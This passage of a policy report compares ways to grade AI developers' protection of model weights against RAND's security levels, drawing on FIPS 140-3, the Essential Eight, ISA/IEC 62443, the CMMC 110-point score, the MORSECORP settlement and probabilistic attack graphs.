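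RAND also relies on controls making up for one another. It requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it expects some layers to fail. Layers can offset each other when an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a thief with a researcher's stolen password still faces a login check that stops 80 percent of attempts and a restricted interface that stops 50 percent. If the two work independently, the thief succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of the time. If the login check weakened to 50 percent and the interface improved to 80 percent, the thief's success rate would be the same. A total score makes sense for these two controls because strength in one can replace strength in the other.

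Suppose the thief could instead bribe a data center technician, with a 40 percent chance of success. A third layer behind the password might cut the chance of success on the password route from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the thief would choose the technician and still succeed 40 percent of the time. A thief who tried both routes would succeed about 41 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent without the third layer. More work on the password route can't bring the total risk below 40 percent. Under a total score, the developer would still get credit for the third layer as if it offset the risk from the technician.

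Layers offset each other only if they fail separately, and one administrator with control over both the login check and the interface could disable them together. Routes can also cross categories. RAND notes that running malicious code overlaps considerably with its other categories of attack, since attackers use it to steal credentials and exploit suppliers. In such a case, a strong control in one category can block a thief who got through a weak one in another. RAND says only that vectors are "often" independent, and that it divided them into categories "primarily for readability". The nine categories are therefore only a rough substitute for the routes a thief could take, and estimating the odds on those routes is much harder for a real developer than in this example.

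### Weakest-link rules in other standards

RAND's levels resemble the more prescriptive kind of framework, and RAND names FIPS 140-3 and ISA/IEC 62443 as examples of that kind. Both rate each area separately, as does Australia's Essential Eight.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. Accredited laboratories test each module. For the previous version of the standard, NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* defines the overall rating as the lowest rating in any area that has levels. The module must also meet every requirement in the areas without levels. A module rated level 4 in every area but one, where it is rated level 2, gets an overall rating of level 2. The certificate also lists the individual ratings, so a buyer can see which area lowered the overall rating.

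According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, FIPS 140-3, the current version, takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which sets four levels in each of 11 areas. The 2025 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, still distinguishes an overall level from the level in each area, and the lowest area level almost certainly still sets the overall one.

A strict rule suits these modules because they are small products with a defined boundary, and a companion standard sets out how laboratories should test them. NIST says those methods are meant to make testing objective and consistent across laboratories. An AI developer is a whole company that keeps changing, and RAND's controls have no equivalent test manual. Even for modules, ISO/IEC warns that conformity alone does not ensure that a module is secure.

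The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, publishes the *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, since updated). The model has levels from Zero to Three for eight security strategies, such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates and regular backups. Like RAND's levels, those above Zero depend on the attacks an organization should withstand. The agency advises organizations to reach the same level in all eight strategies before moving higher, because it designed the strategies to complement each other.

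The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* sets an equally strict rule for assessors. An organization can claim a strategy only if every control in it is "effective" or has an effective alternative, and it can claim a level only if no strategy is missing. Assessors must also take the levels in order, so an organization that has never shown it meets Level One should not start an assessment for Level Two.

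Assessors of RAND's levels could borrow two details from this scheme. One is to mark a control "no visibility" when the assessor could not get adequate evidence on it. Since only effective controls and effective alternatives count, an organization cannot reach a level by withholding evidence. The other is Level Zero, for an organization that doesn't meet Level One. RAND has no such level, so under a literal reading, a developer that fails a single SL1 control has no grade. iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight* reported that the Australian agency restored Level Zero in the same update that introduced the equal-level rule.

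Under the scheme, an organization can still reach a level with an exception if the proper authority has approved it and strong compensating controls cover it. Without such exceptions, a single old server that nobody can update would keep a large organization from reaching the level.

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run factories. Its levels are also called SL1 to SL4 but have nothing to do with RAND's. Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, a chip maker's guide to one part of the series, lists the seven "foundational requirements" under which the standard groups its detailed rules:

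- identification and authentication
- use control
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- restricted data flow
- timely response to events
- resource availability

A product can have a different level for each of the seven. For identification and authentication, for example, a component reaches level 1 if it can identify and authenticate every human user, and level 2 if it can uniquely identify and authenticate each one. Level 3 adds multifactor authentication on all interfaces, and level 4 adds nothing to that rule.

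According to IEC, the international body that publishes the series, the owner of a system divides it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks, and sets a target level for each. In Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the final check is whether the achieved level is at least as high as the target. ISA, the engineering society behind the standards, also refers to an "overall control system SL", a single grade that compensating measures can help to reach.

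Setting a target for each area is more flexible than taking a minimum. A developer would pass if its level in every area was at least the target for that area. If all the targets were 3, this would be the same as requiring a minimum of 3, but some areas may deserve a lower target. For example, resource availability matters a great deal in a factory, where the control system has to keep running, but it matters little for preventing weight theft, and RAND's SL5 list puts security well ahead of availability. A developer allowed to set its own targets, however, might set low ones wherever it was weak.

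### How the weakest-link rule fails

Suppose a developer meets all 262 controls in RAND's 2026 list for SL3, and an assessor has a 1 percent chance of wrongly marking each one unmet. If the errors are independent, the chance that the assessor makes none is:

0.99²⁶² ≈ 0.07

The developer has done everything required and would fail 93 percent of the time. The number of controls and the error rate both matter, as these chances of passing a fully compliant developer show:

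| Controls required | 0.1 percent error rate | 1 percent error rate | 5 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (the example developer's SL3 controls) | 99 percent | 89 percent | 54 percent |
| 40 (RAND's 2024 SL3 items) | 96 percent | 67 percent | 13 percent |
| 106 (RAND's 2024 items for SL1 to SL3) | 90 percent | 34 percent | under 1 percent |
| 262 (RAND's 2026 SL3 list) | 77 percent | 7 percent | close to zero |

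A compliant developer would pass the 262-control list 95 percent of the time only if the assessor made no more than about one such error in every 5,000 marks.

Real errors are probably not independent. An assessor who misunderstands a word that appears in ten controls may get all ten wrong. When errors cluster like this, an assessment is more likely to contain none. If the 262 controls formed 50 groups that an assessor always got right or wrong together, a compliant developer would pass about 61 percent of the time. That figure assumes a 1 percent error rate, which is optimistic. In the small trial by Huang and colleagues, two assessors who scored open-source AI projects would have disagreed on 5 of 30 controls even if they had marked each one only met or unmet.

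A second assessor could recheck every control marked unmet. If the second assessor also has an independent 1 percent chance of error, a compliant developer would wrongly fail a given control only one time in 10,000, and its chance of passing all 262 would rise to 97 percent. The recheck would take little work, since a compliant developer would have only two or three controls marked unmet. It would help less if the wording of a control misled both assessors. If the second assessor repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the chance of passing would be only 27 percent.

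Rechecking only the failures also favors the developer. A real gap now has two chances to be missed, which roughly doubles the probability of missing it, from 1 percent to 2 percent. That seems acceptable on a list this long, but less so for a control that blocks a whole route to the weights. Such a control deserves a second check even when the first assessor marks it met.

Better marking would not fix the rule's other main weakness. A developer missing one of the 262 controls gets the same grade as a developer missing a hundred, so a government could not use the grades to choose between them. The rule also gives developers little reason to make partial improvements. If the example developer started monthly sweeps and finished its insider threat program, it would stay at SL2 until it restricted the research interfaces, which could take months.

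One could defend the weakest-link rule by saying that a security level describes which attackers will fail and is not a reward for effort. This is a good defense when the missing control is the one on research interfaces, because a dishonest researcher can then copy the weights however many other controls the developer has. It is weaker when the missing control is the risk register, which does not stop any attacker by itself, but the rule treats both gaps the same.

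### How a total score fails

An aggregate score is much less sensitive to marking errors. With an 80 percent threshold, a developer needs 210 of the 262 controls and can miss 52. An assessor with a 1 percent error rate would wrongly fail a compliant developer on two or three controls, which would not affect the result.

The same tolerance lets a developer leave a serious weakness unfixed. If the 262 controls were spread evenly over RAND's nine categories of attack, each category would have about 29. A developer could then meet none of the controls in one category, miss 23 elsewhere and still pass.

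RAND's shorter 2024 list shows what this could look like. With forty SL3 items, an 80 percent threshold allows eight to be missing. A developer could leave out these eight:

- all four personnel items: the insider threat program, security training, the scheme for reporting security risks, and telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights
- all three physical security items for the weights: guarded or locked data centers, sweeps for intruders and sweeps for unauthorized devices
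- penetration testing of physical access

The developer would meet 32 of the 40 items and pass. It would still have the guards and visitor logs that SL2 requires, and its restricted interfaces would hinder a dishonest employee. But it would have almost none of the security measures for staff and buildings that SL3 adds, although insiders are among the attackers SL3 should stop.

Weighting can make only a limited number of controls decisive. A control is decisive if its share of the total weight is larger than the share a developer can lose and still pass. With an 80 percent threshold, that means more than 20 percent of the total, so at most four controls can be decisive. With a 95 percent threshold, at most 19 can. A commissioner who thinks that ten controls are each indispensable cannot make them all decisive with an 80 percent threshold, whatever weights they choose. The point system for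 US defense contractors gives some requirements more weight, but any weighted total has the same limit.

The weights are also hard to defend, because RAND's experts disagreed about which measures matter most. Two commissioners could choose quite different weights and both cite experts. A threshold still produces a sudden drop in grade. Under the 80 percent rule, a developer with 210 controls passes and one with 209 fails, so one marking error could reverse either result.

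### Must-pass controls with a score

Most of these problems come from treating all controls alike. A grader could instead name a few must-pass controls and score the others. The developer would then reach the level only if it met every must-pass control and its total score reached the threshold.

Limiting the must-pass controls to a short list reduces the effect of marking errors. With ten must-pass controls and a 1 percent error rate, a compliant developer would pass about 90 percent of the time even on the 262-control list, compared with 7 percent under the weakest-link rule. Ten controls are also few enough for two assessors to mark them all and test each one thoroughly.

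RAND's comments suggest which controls to make mandatory first. RAND stresses limited access, hardened interfaces and layered defenses at SL3. It also says that keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems is critical at SL2, because many other protections depend on it. Of the example developer's twelve controls, these comments point to centralized weight storage, restricted interfaces and two independent security layers. The developer fails the control on restricted interfaces, so it cannot reach SL3 however high its score.

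The result depends heavily on which controls the commissioner leaves off the must-pass list. If the developer restricted its research interfaces, it would meet all three must-pass controls and ten of twelve overall, or 83 percent. With an 80 percent threshold, it would reach SL3 with half an insider threat program. RAND describes reducing insider risk as a key goal of SL3, so there is a strong case for adding the program to the list. But there is some case for adding many other controls, and if most of them were added, the method would in effect be the weakest-link rule again.

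A useful test is whether leaving out the control would open a route to the model weights that no other strong control blocks. Leaving out the control on research interfaces would, because researchers already have accounts, approved computers and a reason to use the weights. Leaving out a honeypot would not, since it only helps to detect an attacker whom other controls might also detect. The quarterly sweeps are a closer call, but guards and locked doors still make it hard to plant a device near the weights. This test needs some judgment about routes, though much less than choosing a scoring weight for every control.

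### A minimum score in every category of attack

Another hybrid applies RAND's argument about independent paths. The assessor scores the controls that address each of the nine categories of attack and requires a minimum score in every category. A strong control can then make up for a weak one in the same category but not in another.

RAND doesn't assign its controls to attack categories, so the assignments below are one reasonable attempt. They leave out red-teaming, compromise assessment and NIST SP 800-171, which are relevant to nearly every category. An unfinished control counts as unmet.

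| Category of attack | Controls counted | Example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized code | Software inventory, anomaly detection | 2 of 2 |
| Stolen credentials | Multiparty authorization, anomaly detection, restricted interfaces | 2 of 3 |
| Undermining access control | Two independent layers | 1 of 1 |
| Bypassing the security system | Centralized storage, restricted interfaces | 1 of 2 |
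| AI-specific attacks | Software inventory | 1 of 1 |
| Isolated networks and intercepted signals | Sweeps for unauthorized devices | 0 of 1 |
| Physical intrusion | Guarded data centers, sweeps for unauthorized devices | 1 of 2 |
| Suppliers | Software inventory | 1 of 1 |
| Human intelligence | Insider threat program, restricted interfaces, multiparty authorization | 1 of 3 |

If the commissioner requires at least half of the controls in every category, the developer fails in two categories. The low score for human intelligence fairly reflects its main problem, which is how easily a bribed researcher could take the weights. The zero for isolated networks and intercepted signals comes entirely from the sweeps, arguably the mildest of its three gaps. Under this rule, a category's only control becomes must-pass, whether or not it should be.

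A longer list reduces this problem. If each category had about 29 controls and an 80 percent minimum, a developer could miss five in each, and an occasional marking error would rarely change the result. The developer could still miss 45 controls in total, but no more than five in any one category.

Within a category, however, the score still lets a strong control make up for a weak one, even when they address different attacks. RAND's physical intrusion category includes both armed break-ins and secretly planting a device, and better guards do little to detect a device that an employee brought in. Human intelligence includes both bribing existing staff and placing a candidate in a job, and background checks at hiring work much better against the second than the first. Scoring each of RAND's 38 attack vectors separately would fix this, but many vectors would then have only one or two controls,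 so the rule would be almost as strict as requiring every control.

### A profile instead of a grade

The assessor can also decline to combine the areas at all and report a level for each, as in ISA/IEC 62443. RAND's SL3 table sorts its items under headings, and the example developer's twelve controls fall under five of them. If an area needs all its controls to reach SL3, the profile is:

| Area | Controls met | Level |
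|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 6 of 8 | SL2 |
| Network and other sensitive assets | 1 of 1 | SL3 |
| Personnel security | 0 of 1 | SL2 |
| Security assurance and testing | 1 of 1 | SL3 |
| Other organization policies | 1 of 1 | SL3 |

The profile shows at once that the developer's shortfalls concern the weights themselves and its staff. It also gives credit for strong areas without letting them make up for the weak ones.

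But if a developer has promised to reach SL3 before it trains a certain model, somebody still has to decide whether this profile is enough. Readers may also combine the ratings themselves and count three SL3 areas out of five as "mostly SL3", even though weight security is the area that matters most. FIPS certificates address this by giving both the area ratings and an overall rating equal to the lowest, which here would be SL2.

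Dividing the example developer's profile by type of attacker, with SL3 against criminal gangs and SL2 against insiders, would be misleading. An assessor might prefer this because RAND's SL3 list combines the measures needed against both groups, and some of those measures work against only one. But a gang that takes over a researcher's account has the same access as the researcher, so the unrestricted research interfaces would help both gangs and insiders. RAND also says that reducing insider risk reduces the risk from attackers who can masquerade as insiders.

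The rules differ most in how they respond to improvements. The example developer could start sweeping monthly, restrict its research interfaces, or do both, with its insider threat program still half built:

| Rule | Now | Monthly sweeps | Restricted research interfaces | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every control required | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |
| Plain count of SL3 controls | 75 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent | 92 percent |
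| 80 percent of SL3 controls required | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Three must-pass controls and 80 percent | SL2 | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 |
| At least half in every attack category | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 | SL3 |
| Profile: weight security / personnel | SL2 / SL2 | SL2 / SL2 | SL2 / SL2 | SL3 / SL2 |

Under the plain 80 percent rule, the developer could reach SL3 just by sweeping its premises more often, while its researchers could still copy the weights. Both hybrids that produce a single grade prevent this, but they would award SL3 if the developer also stopped researchers from copying the weights, even though it still doesn't rescreen people with access to them. A commissioner who objects to that can make the insider threat program a must-pass control, and should do so before seeing any developer's marks.

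## The 110-point score used for US defense contractors

The US Defense Department already gives contractors that hold sensitive government information a weighted score out of 110 for how fully they have implemented NIST SP 800-171. An AI developer with defense contracts may offer this score as evidence that it meets RAND's SL3 item on the same standard.

The department issued version 1.2.1 of its method in June 2020. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reprints that version for organizations seeking government funding. The department later wrote the method into federal regulations as part of CMMC, its program for checking contractors' security. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* gives the rule as of June 2026, with the same point values.

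### Starting at 110 and subtracting

A contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement in the second revision of SP 800-171. It then loses 5, 3 or 1 points for each requirement it does not meet, depending on the damage the gap could do. Counting the requirements at each value gives this breakdown:

| Points lost if unmet | What the gap could lead to | Requirements | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
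| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of the information | 42 | 210 |
| 3 | A specific and confined effect | 14 | 42 |
| 5, or 3 if partly effective | Depends on how far the contractor got | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 | 51 |
| None | No score at all (the system security plan) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 110 | 313 |

A contractor that met only the security plan requirement would score 110 − 313 = −203, which matches the minimum score in *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a slide deck from the DoD's chief information officer.

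The score is easy to misread as a percentage because a contractor starts with 110 points but can lose 313. A contractor that met 88 of the 110 requirements, or 80 percent, would score 0 if the 22 it missed were worth five points each. One that missed only the 51 one-point requirements would score 59. The minimum passing score of 88 is 80 percent of 110, but a contractor can lose only 22 of the 313 points, or 7 percent, and still pass.

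The total also does not show which requirements are missing. A score of 105 could mean that a contractor lets unauthorized people into its network, or that it has five minor gaps.

A requirement counts as met only if final, approved evidence shows that the company meets every applicable objective, so the example developer's quarterly sweeps would fail. Draft policies do not count as evidence. A requirement that does not apply, such as one on public-facing systems at a company that has none, counts as met.

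### The two cases of partial credit

The department gives partial credit for only two requirements, the first of which is multifactor authentication. A contractor loses 5 points if no users have it and 3 points if only remote and privileged users (such as administrators) have it. The department deducts less in the second case because companies usually start with those users, who are fewer and more critical. According to the DoD CIO slides, a contractor that protects only its general users loses all 5 points.

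The second is encryption, which contractors must use to protect the information, with modules that have passed FIPS 140 testing. A contractor loses 3 points if it encrypts with an untested module and 5 if it does not encrypt. The software or hardware that runs the encryption must have passed the testing even if the algorithm is approved.

Both cases depend on a defined stage of the work, so assessors don't have to estimate proportions. In an example from the 2020 method, a contractor has finished 75 percent of its multifactor authentication rollout and has a plan for the rest, but the requirement still counts as not implemented.

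### No score without a security plan

A contractor must have a system security plan, which describes each system, its boundaries, its connections to other systems and how the contractor meets each requirement. If the plan is missing or out of date, the assessor records that the assessment could not be completed. The department explains in the 2020 method that assessors work from the plan, so they have nothing to assess without it.

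A grader of model-weight security could likewise require an inventory of copies before calculating a total. This seems better than deducting a few points for a missing inventory.

A contractor also needs a plan of action for each unmet requirement. The plan earns no points for the unfinished work, but a contractor with no plan loses another 3. The department counts some requirements as met despite known gaps, including temporary faults that the contractor is fixing and lasting exceptions, such as specialized equipment, that its security plan describes. A contractor can therefore score the full 110 with a few documented gaps.

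### How the department justified the point values

NIST does not rank the requirements in SP 800-171. The Department of Defense set each requirement's point value itself, based on what could happen to the network and its data if the requirement were not met, and gave examples for each value.

A contractor loses 5 points for failing to limit access to authorized users, because that failure makes its other access rules useless. It also loses 5 for failing to control removable media, such as USB drives, since someone could carry out large amounts of data or bring in malicious software. It loses 3 for failing to encrypt information on mobile devices, because this endangers data on the device but not on the network. It loses 1 for reusing old user identifiers too soon, since a user might gain access that nobody approved.

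The standard has basic requirements and derived ones that supplement them. Of the 31 basic requirements, 23 are worth 5 points, compared with 19 of the 79 derived ones. The department argues that many derived requirements do nothing if the basic one above them is missing. This reasoning is similar to the test for must-pass controls.

The department bases these point values on reasoned judgment, not breach statistics. They are still easier to challenge than a bare list of numbers, because a critic can dispute the stated consequence.

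### Where the values fit model weights badly

The point values are based on a contractor with many files spread across a network, such as drawings, specifications and test results. One lost laptop would expose only some of those files, but a laptop that holds a copy of the model weights would expose all of the weights. Deducting only 3 points for unencrypted mobile devices, or for storage media that the wrong people can reach, is therefore not justified when the device or media holds such a copy. Both gaps then deserve a 5-point deduction.

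Several one-point requirements also look too light. SP 800-171 requires contractors to:

- control where sensitive information can flow
- separate duties so that one person acting alone can do less harm
- train staff to recognize and report signs of an insider threat
- protect the information while it is in storage

A contractor that ignored all four would lose 4 points in total, fewer than the 5 it would lose for failing to authorize wireless connections before allowing them. That ordering may suit a manufacturer whose office network holds its drawings, but a developer worried about a dishonest researcher would probably reverse it.

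Other values carry over well. Monitoring inbound and outbound traffic is worth 5 points, which suits a weight file of several terabytes. The file also fits on a portable drive, so 5 points for removable media seems right too.

The larger problem, which different point values would not fix, is that SP 800-171 is meant to keep information from people without permission to see it, whereas RAND's SL3 is also meant to stop people with permission from copying the weights. The closest requirement in SP 800-171 limits users to the functions they are authorized to perform, but the company decides what to authorize, so a developer could score 110 even if it gave every researcher full read access to the weights.

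If an assessor assigned new values to all 110 requirements, the result would no longer be comparable with the scores that contractors report. It seems simpler to keep the official score, use it only for RAND's SP 800-171 item, and list beside it any unmet requirements that matter especially for model weights.

### A different rule at each CMMC level

CMMC has three levels, and the department uses the 5, 3 and 1 values only at Level 2. At Level 1, which covers basic safeguards, a contractor must meet every requirement and gets no partial credit.

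Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, a supplement to SP 800-171 for information that sophisticated attackers are likely to target. Each is worth one point, so the score is the number met. A contractor cannot begin a Level 3 assessment until it has the maximum Level 2 score on the systems that Level 3 will cover.

The department therefore doesn't let a contractor use points from one level to make up for missing requirements at another, and RAND's cumulative clause doesn't allow this either. A grader could apply the same rule by requiring everything in SL1 and SL2 first and then scoring SL3 separately, which is how the example developer's twelve controls work.

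Giving the 24 additional requirements equal values is harder to defend than the entry condition. The department justifies this on the grounds that contractors must already have met all of Level 2, but that does not show that the additional requirements matter equally.

### The rollout in late 2026

The department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025. In the first phase, contractors assessed themselves at Level 1 or 2 and reported the result. Under the original schedule, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, independent assessors were to begin certifying contractors at Level 2 on November 10, 2026. Level 3 certifications were to follow in 2027, and all the requirements were to apply to contract awards in 2028.

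On July 13, 2026, the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended the second phase. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), kept the self-assessments in force. The law blog Byte Back (2026) describes a companion memo directing officials to remove independent Level 2 assessments and government Level 3 assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that the duty to implement SP 800-171 did not change. The government is enforcing it through self-assessments and a limited number of its own assessments.

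The department's main complaint about the program was its cost to small companies. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company testified at a House hearing on November 18, while the pause was still in force. He or she said that preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and making any fixes would cost just under $200,000. Witnesses also complained that unclear labels on government information forced them to secure far more than necessary. Neither complaint applies much to a frontier AI developer, which can spend tens of millions of dollars training one model and knows which file it has to protect.

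Another criticism, that the program relies too much on assessments of a single point in time, does apply. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted to reduce that reliance. The department was then reading more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. By late October the task force reviewing the program had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

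The pause does not remove RAND's SL3 item on CMMC Level 3, because that item never included the assessment process. The pause does mean fewer developers will have an independent certificate to show. Still, 78.2 percent of respondents to a summer 2026 survey by Redspin were continuing toward certification or already had it at Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin has an interest in that result because it carries out CMMC assessments.

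### How far to trust a self-reported score

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the best-documented case of a gap between a reported score and a later one. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the government's records until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted these facts in a $4.6 million settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) dates the announcement to March 26, 2025, and describes the settlement as the first over a contractor's failure to update its own score after a lower outside result.

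The two scores are 246 points apart. They describe dates eighteen months apart, so some of the difference could be a real decline in security, but that is unlikely to explain most of it. MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the standard at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. It also had no consolidated security plan until January 2021, the month it reported the score of 104.

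The consultant found that MORSECORP had implemented only 22 percent of the controls, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. The score of −142 means that the company lost 252 of the 313 points and kept 61, or 19 percent. The weighted and unweighted results are close because the gaps were spread across the whole list. Point values make more difference for a company with only a few gaps, because its score depends on how many points those particular controls carry.

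The MORSECORP case reached the government through a whistleblower and cannot show how common such errors are, but another settlement suggests that the company was not alone. In November 2026 the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). The government did not have to allege a data breach.

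Survey evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their scores even as those scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, covered two surveys from the same week, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell to contractors and benefit when their customers feel unprepared. The surveys measure only contractors' opinions of their scores. Having outside assessors rescore a random sample would be a better test.

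The department built some of this doubt into its 2020 method, which attaches a level of confidence to every score:

| Who assesses | What they do | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor | Reviews its own security plan against the requirements | Low |
| Trained department staff | Read the plan for descriptions that may not meet a requirement | Medium |
| Trained department staff | Examine evidence and watch demonstrations, preferably on site | High |

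An assessor of an AI developer should record the confidence label along with the score. A 110 that the developer gave itself is low-confidence evidence for RAND's SP 800-171 item, and the assessor could leave the item unverified until someone outside the company has checked at least the five-point requirements. The developer may honestly believe its score and still be wrong, because it scores itself using its own reading of the requirements.

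### The example developer on a 5, 3 and 1 scale

The same question about consequences can be used to assign points to the example developer's twelve controls. A control is worth five points if its absence could let someone take the whole file or get past the other defenses, three if the effect would be more confined or the control mainly finds weaknesses and intruders, and one if it helps indirectly.

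| Value | Controls met | Controls unmet | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Centralized storage, multiparty authorization, two independent layers | Restricted interfaces, insider threat program | 15 of 25 |
| 3 | Guarded data centers, anomaly detection, compromise assessment, NIST SP 800-171, red-teaming | None | 15 of 15 |
| 1 | Software inventory | Sweeps for unauthorized devices | 1 of 2 |
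| Total | | | 31 of 42 |

The developer earns 31 of 42 points, or 73.8 percent, close to the 75 percent it would get if every control counted equally. The scores are close because the three controls it doesn't meet, two heavily weighted and one lightly weighted, average 3.7 points, and all twelve controls average 3.5.

Some of these values are debatable. A commissioner could assign 5 points to guarded data centers, because a thief who steals the right drives may have the weights. The developer would then earn 33 of 44 points, or 75 percent. The 3 points for SP 800-171 are odder, because a developer with one minor gap in the standard would lose the same 3 points as a developer with MORSECORP's score of −142.

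The point values make a larger difference to what the developer would gain by improving:

| Situation | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 31 | 73.8 percent |
| Assessor accepts the substitute for monthly sweeps | 32 | 76.2 percent |
| Substitute accepted, and the interface gap costs 3 points instead of 5 | 34 | 81.0 percent |
| Developer finishes only its insider threat program | 36 | 85.7 percent |
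| Developer restricts only its research interfaces | 36 | 85.7 percent |

With these point values, fixing the sweeps adds 2.4 percentage points and restricting the research interfaces adds 11.9, whereas a plain count gives 8.3 for either. This gives a manager trying to raise the score a good reason to start with the interfaces. The disagreement between Assessors A and B over quarterly sweeps also matters much less. But the developer could pass an 80 percent threshold by finishing its insider program while researchers could still copy the model weights, so the point values do not replace a must-pass rule.

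The 81.0 percent figure depends on treating the interfaces like multifactor authentication, with a smaller deduction because the developer has covered four environments out of five. The department's reasoning does not support the smaller deduction, because it gives partial credit to contractors that protect their most critical users first, and the example developer has left out the people with the most direct access to the weights. The developer is more like a contractor that protects general users but not administrators, which loses all 5 points.

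The percentages also make the developer look better than the department's own method would. Under that method, the developer would start with 12 points, one for each control, and lose 11, scoring 1 on a scale from −30 to 12. Even with the substitute and the smaller deduction, it would score only 4. A commissioner who borrows the point values and an 80 percent threshold has to decide what the 80 percent refers to. The 34 points pass if it refers to the 42 points available, but on the department's scale the developer would need at least 9.6 out of 12, so it could lose no more than two points.

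## Weighting controls by the routes to the weights

The 5, 3 and 1 scale gives every developer the same points for a control, regardless of the developer's other controls. But a locked door matters much more if it is the only barrier between a thief and the machines that hold the weights than if the thief would still face three others. An assessor could instead map the routes a thief might take, list the controls on each, and value each control by how much it lowers the thief's overall chance of success. Security researchers have worked on versions of this idea since the late 1990s.

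### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. Each point is a stage of the attack, such as having an ordinary user's access to one machine, and each line is an action that takes the attacker from one stage to the next. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of the field, traces the term to work from 1998. That year, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, by Swiler and Phillips, criticized existing scanning tools for checking a "laundry list" of weaknesses without showing how they lead to a break-in. Counting how many of RAND's forty SL3 items a developer meets has much the same limitation.

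Swiler and Phillips proposed a program that would combine a library of generic attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment to draw the routes open to that attacker. The profile serves a similar purpose to RAND's attacker classes. Swiler and Phillips suggested that a business owner might accept a fairly high chance of a break-in by a "national-scale" effort but only a small chance of one by an average attacker.

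Each line in the graph is labeled with the attacker's probability of success or the effort required, so a standard route-finding algorithm can find the easiest routes. An administrator can then change the network description and run the program again to see how much a new defense would help. Swiler and Phillips suggested getting the probabilities from expert polls, records of past attacks and experiments. Because these would only be estimates, they advised looking at every route that is nearly as easy as the easiest one.

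A decade later, Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, set out rules for combining the probabilities into one score. If an attacker must complete several steps in sequence, the chances multiply:

chance of completing a route = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If several routes lead to the same goal, the attacker fails only by failing on all of them:

chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₖ)

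Each *p* is the chance of getting past one step, and each *r* is the chance of completing one route. Both formulas assume that success at one step, or on one route, does not affect the chances for the others. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and leave removing it to future work.

Their example is a small network in which three routes lead to full control of a database server. All three end with the same difficult step, which attackers manage 10 percent of the time. An attacker has about an 87 percent chance of reaching that step, so the overall score is 0.087. Closing the most direct route would lower the score to about 0.054. Halving the chance of success at the shared last step would lower it to about 0.044, even though all three routes would stay open. A control on a step that many routes share can therefore be worth more than one that closes a single route.

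Singhal and Ou (2011) describe a similar method for company networks in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, published by NIST. They start from the premise that counting weaknesses cannot show how secure a network is. They convert the difficulty of exploiting a software flaw, taken from its CVSS rating, into a probability of 0.2 for high difficulty, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. In one example, the flaw on a database server has a severity of 8.5 out of 10, but it adds little risk because an attacker can reach that server only by first taking over a web server whose flaw is harder to exploit. The chance of compromising the database server is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

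Some of their numbers have weaker support. When they add employees' computers to the network, they set the chance that an employee visits a malicious website at 0.8. The person running the analysis has to supply this figure, perhaps after surveying administrators.

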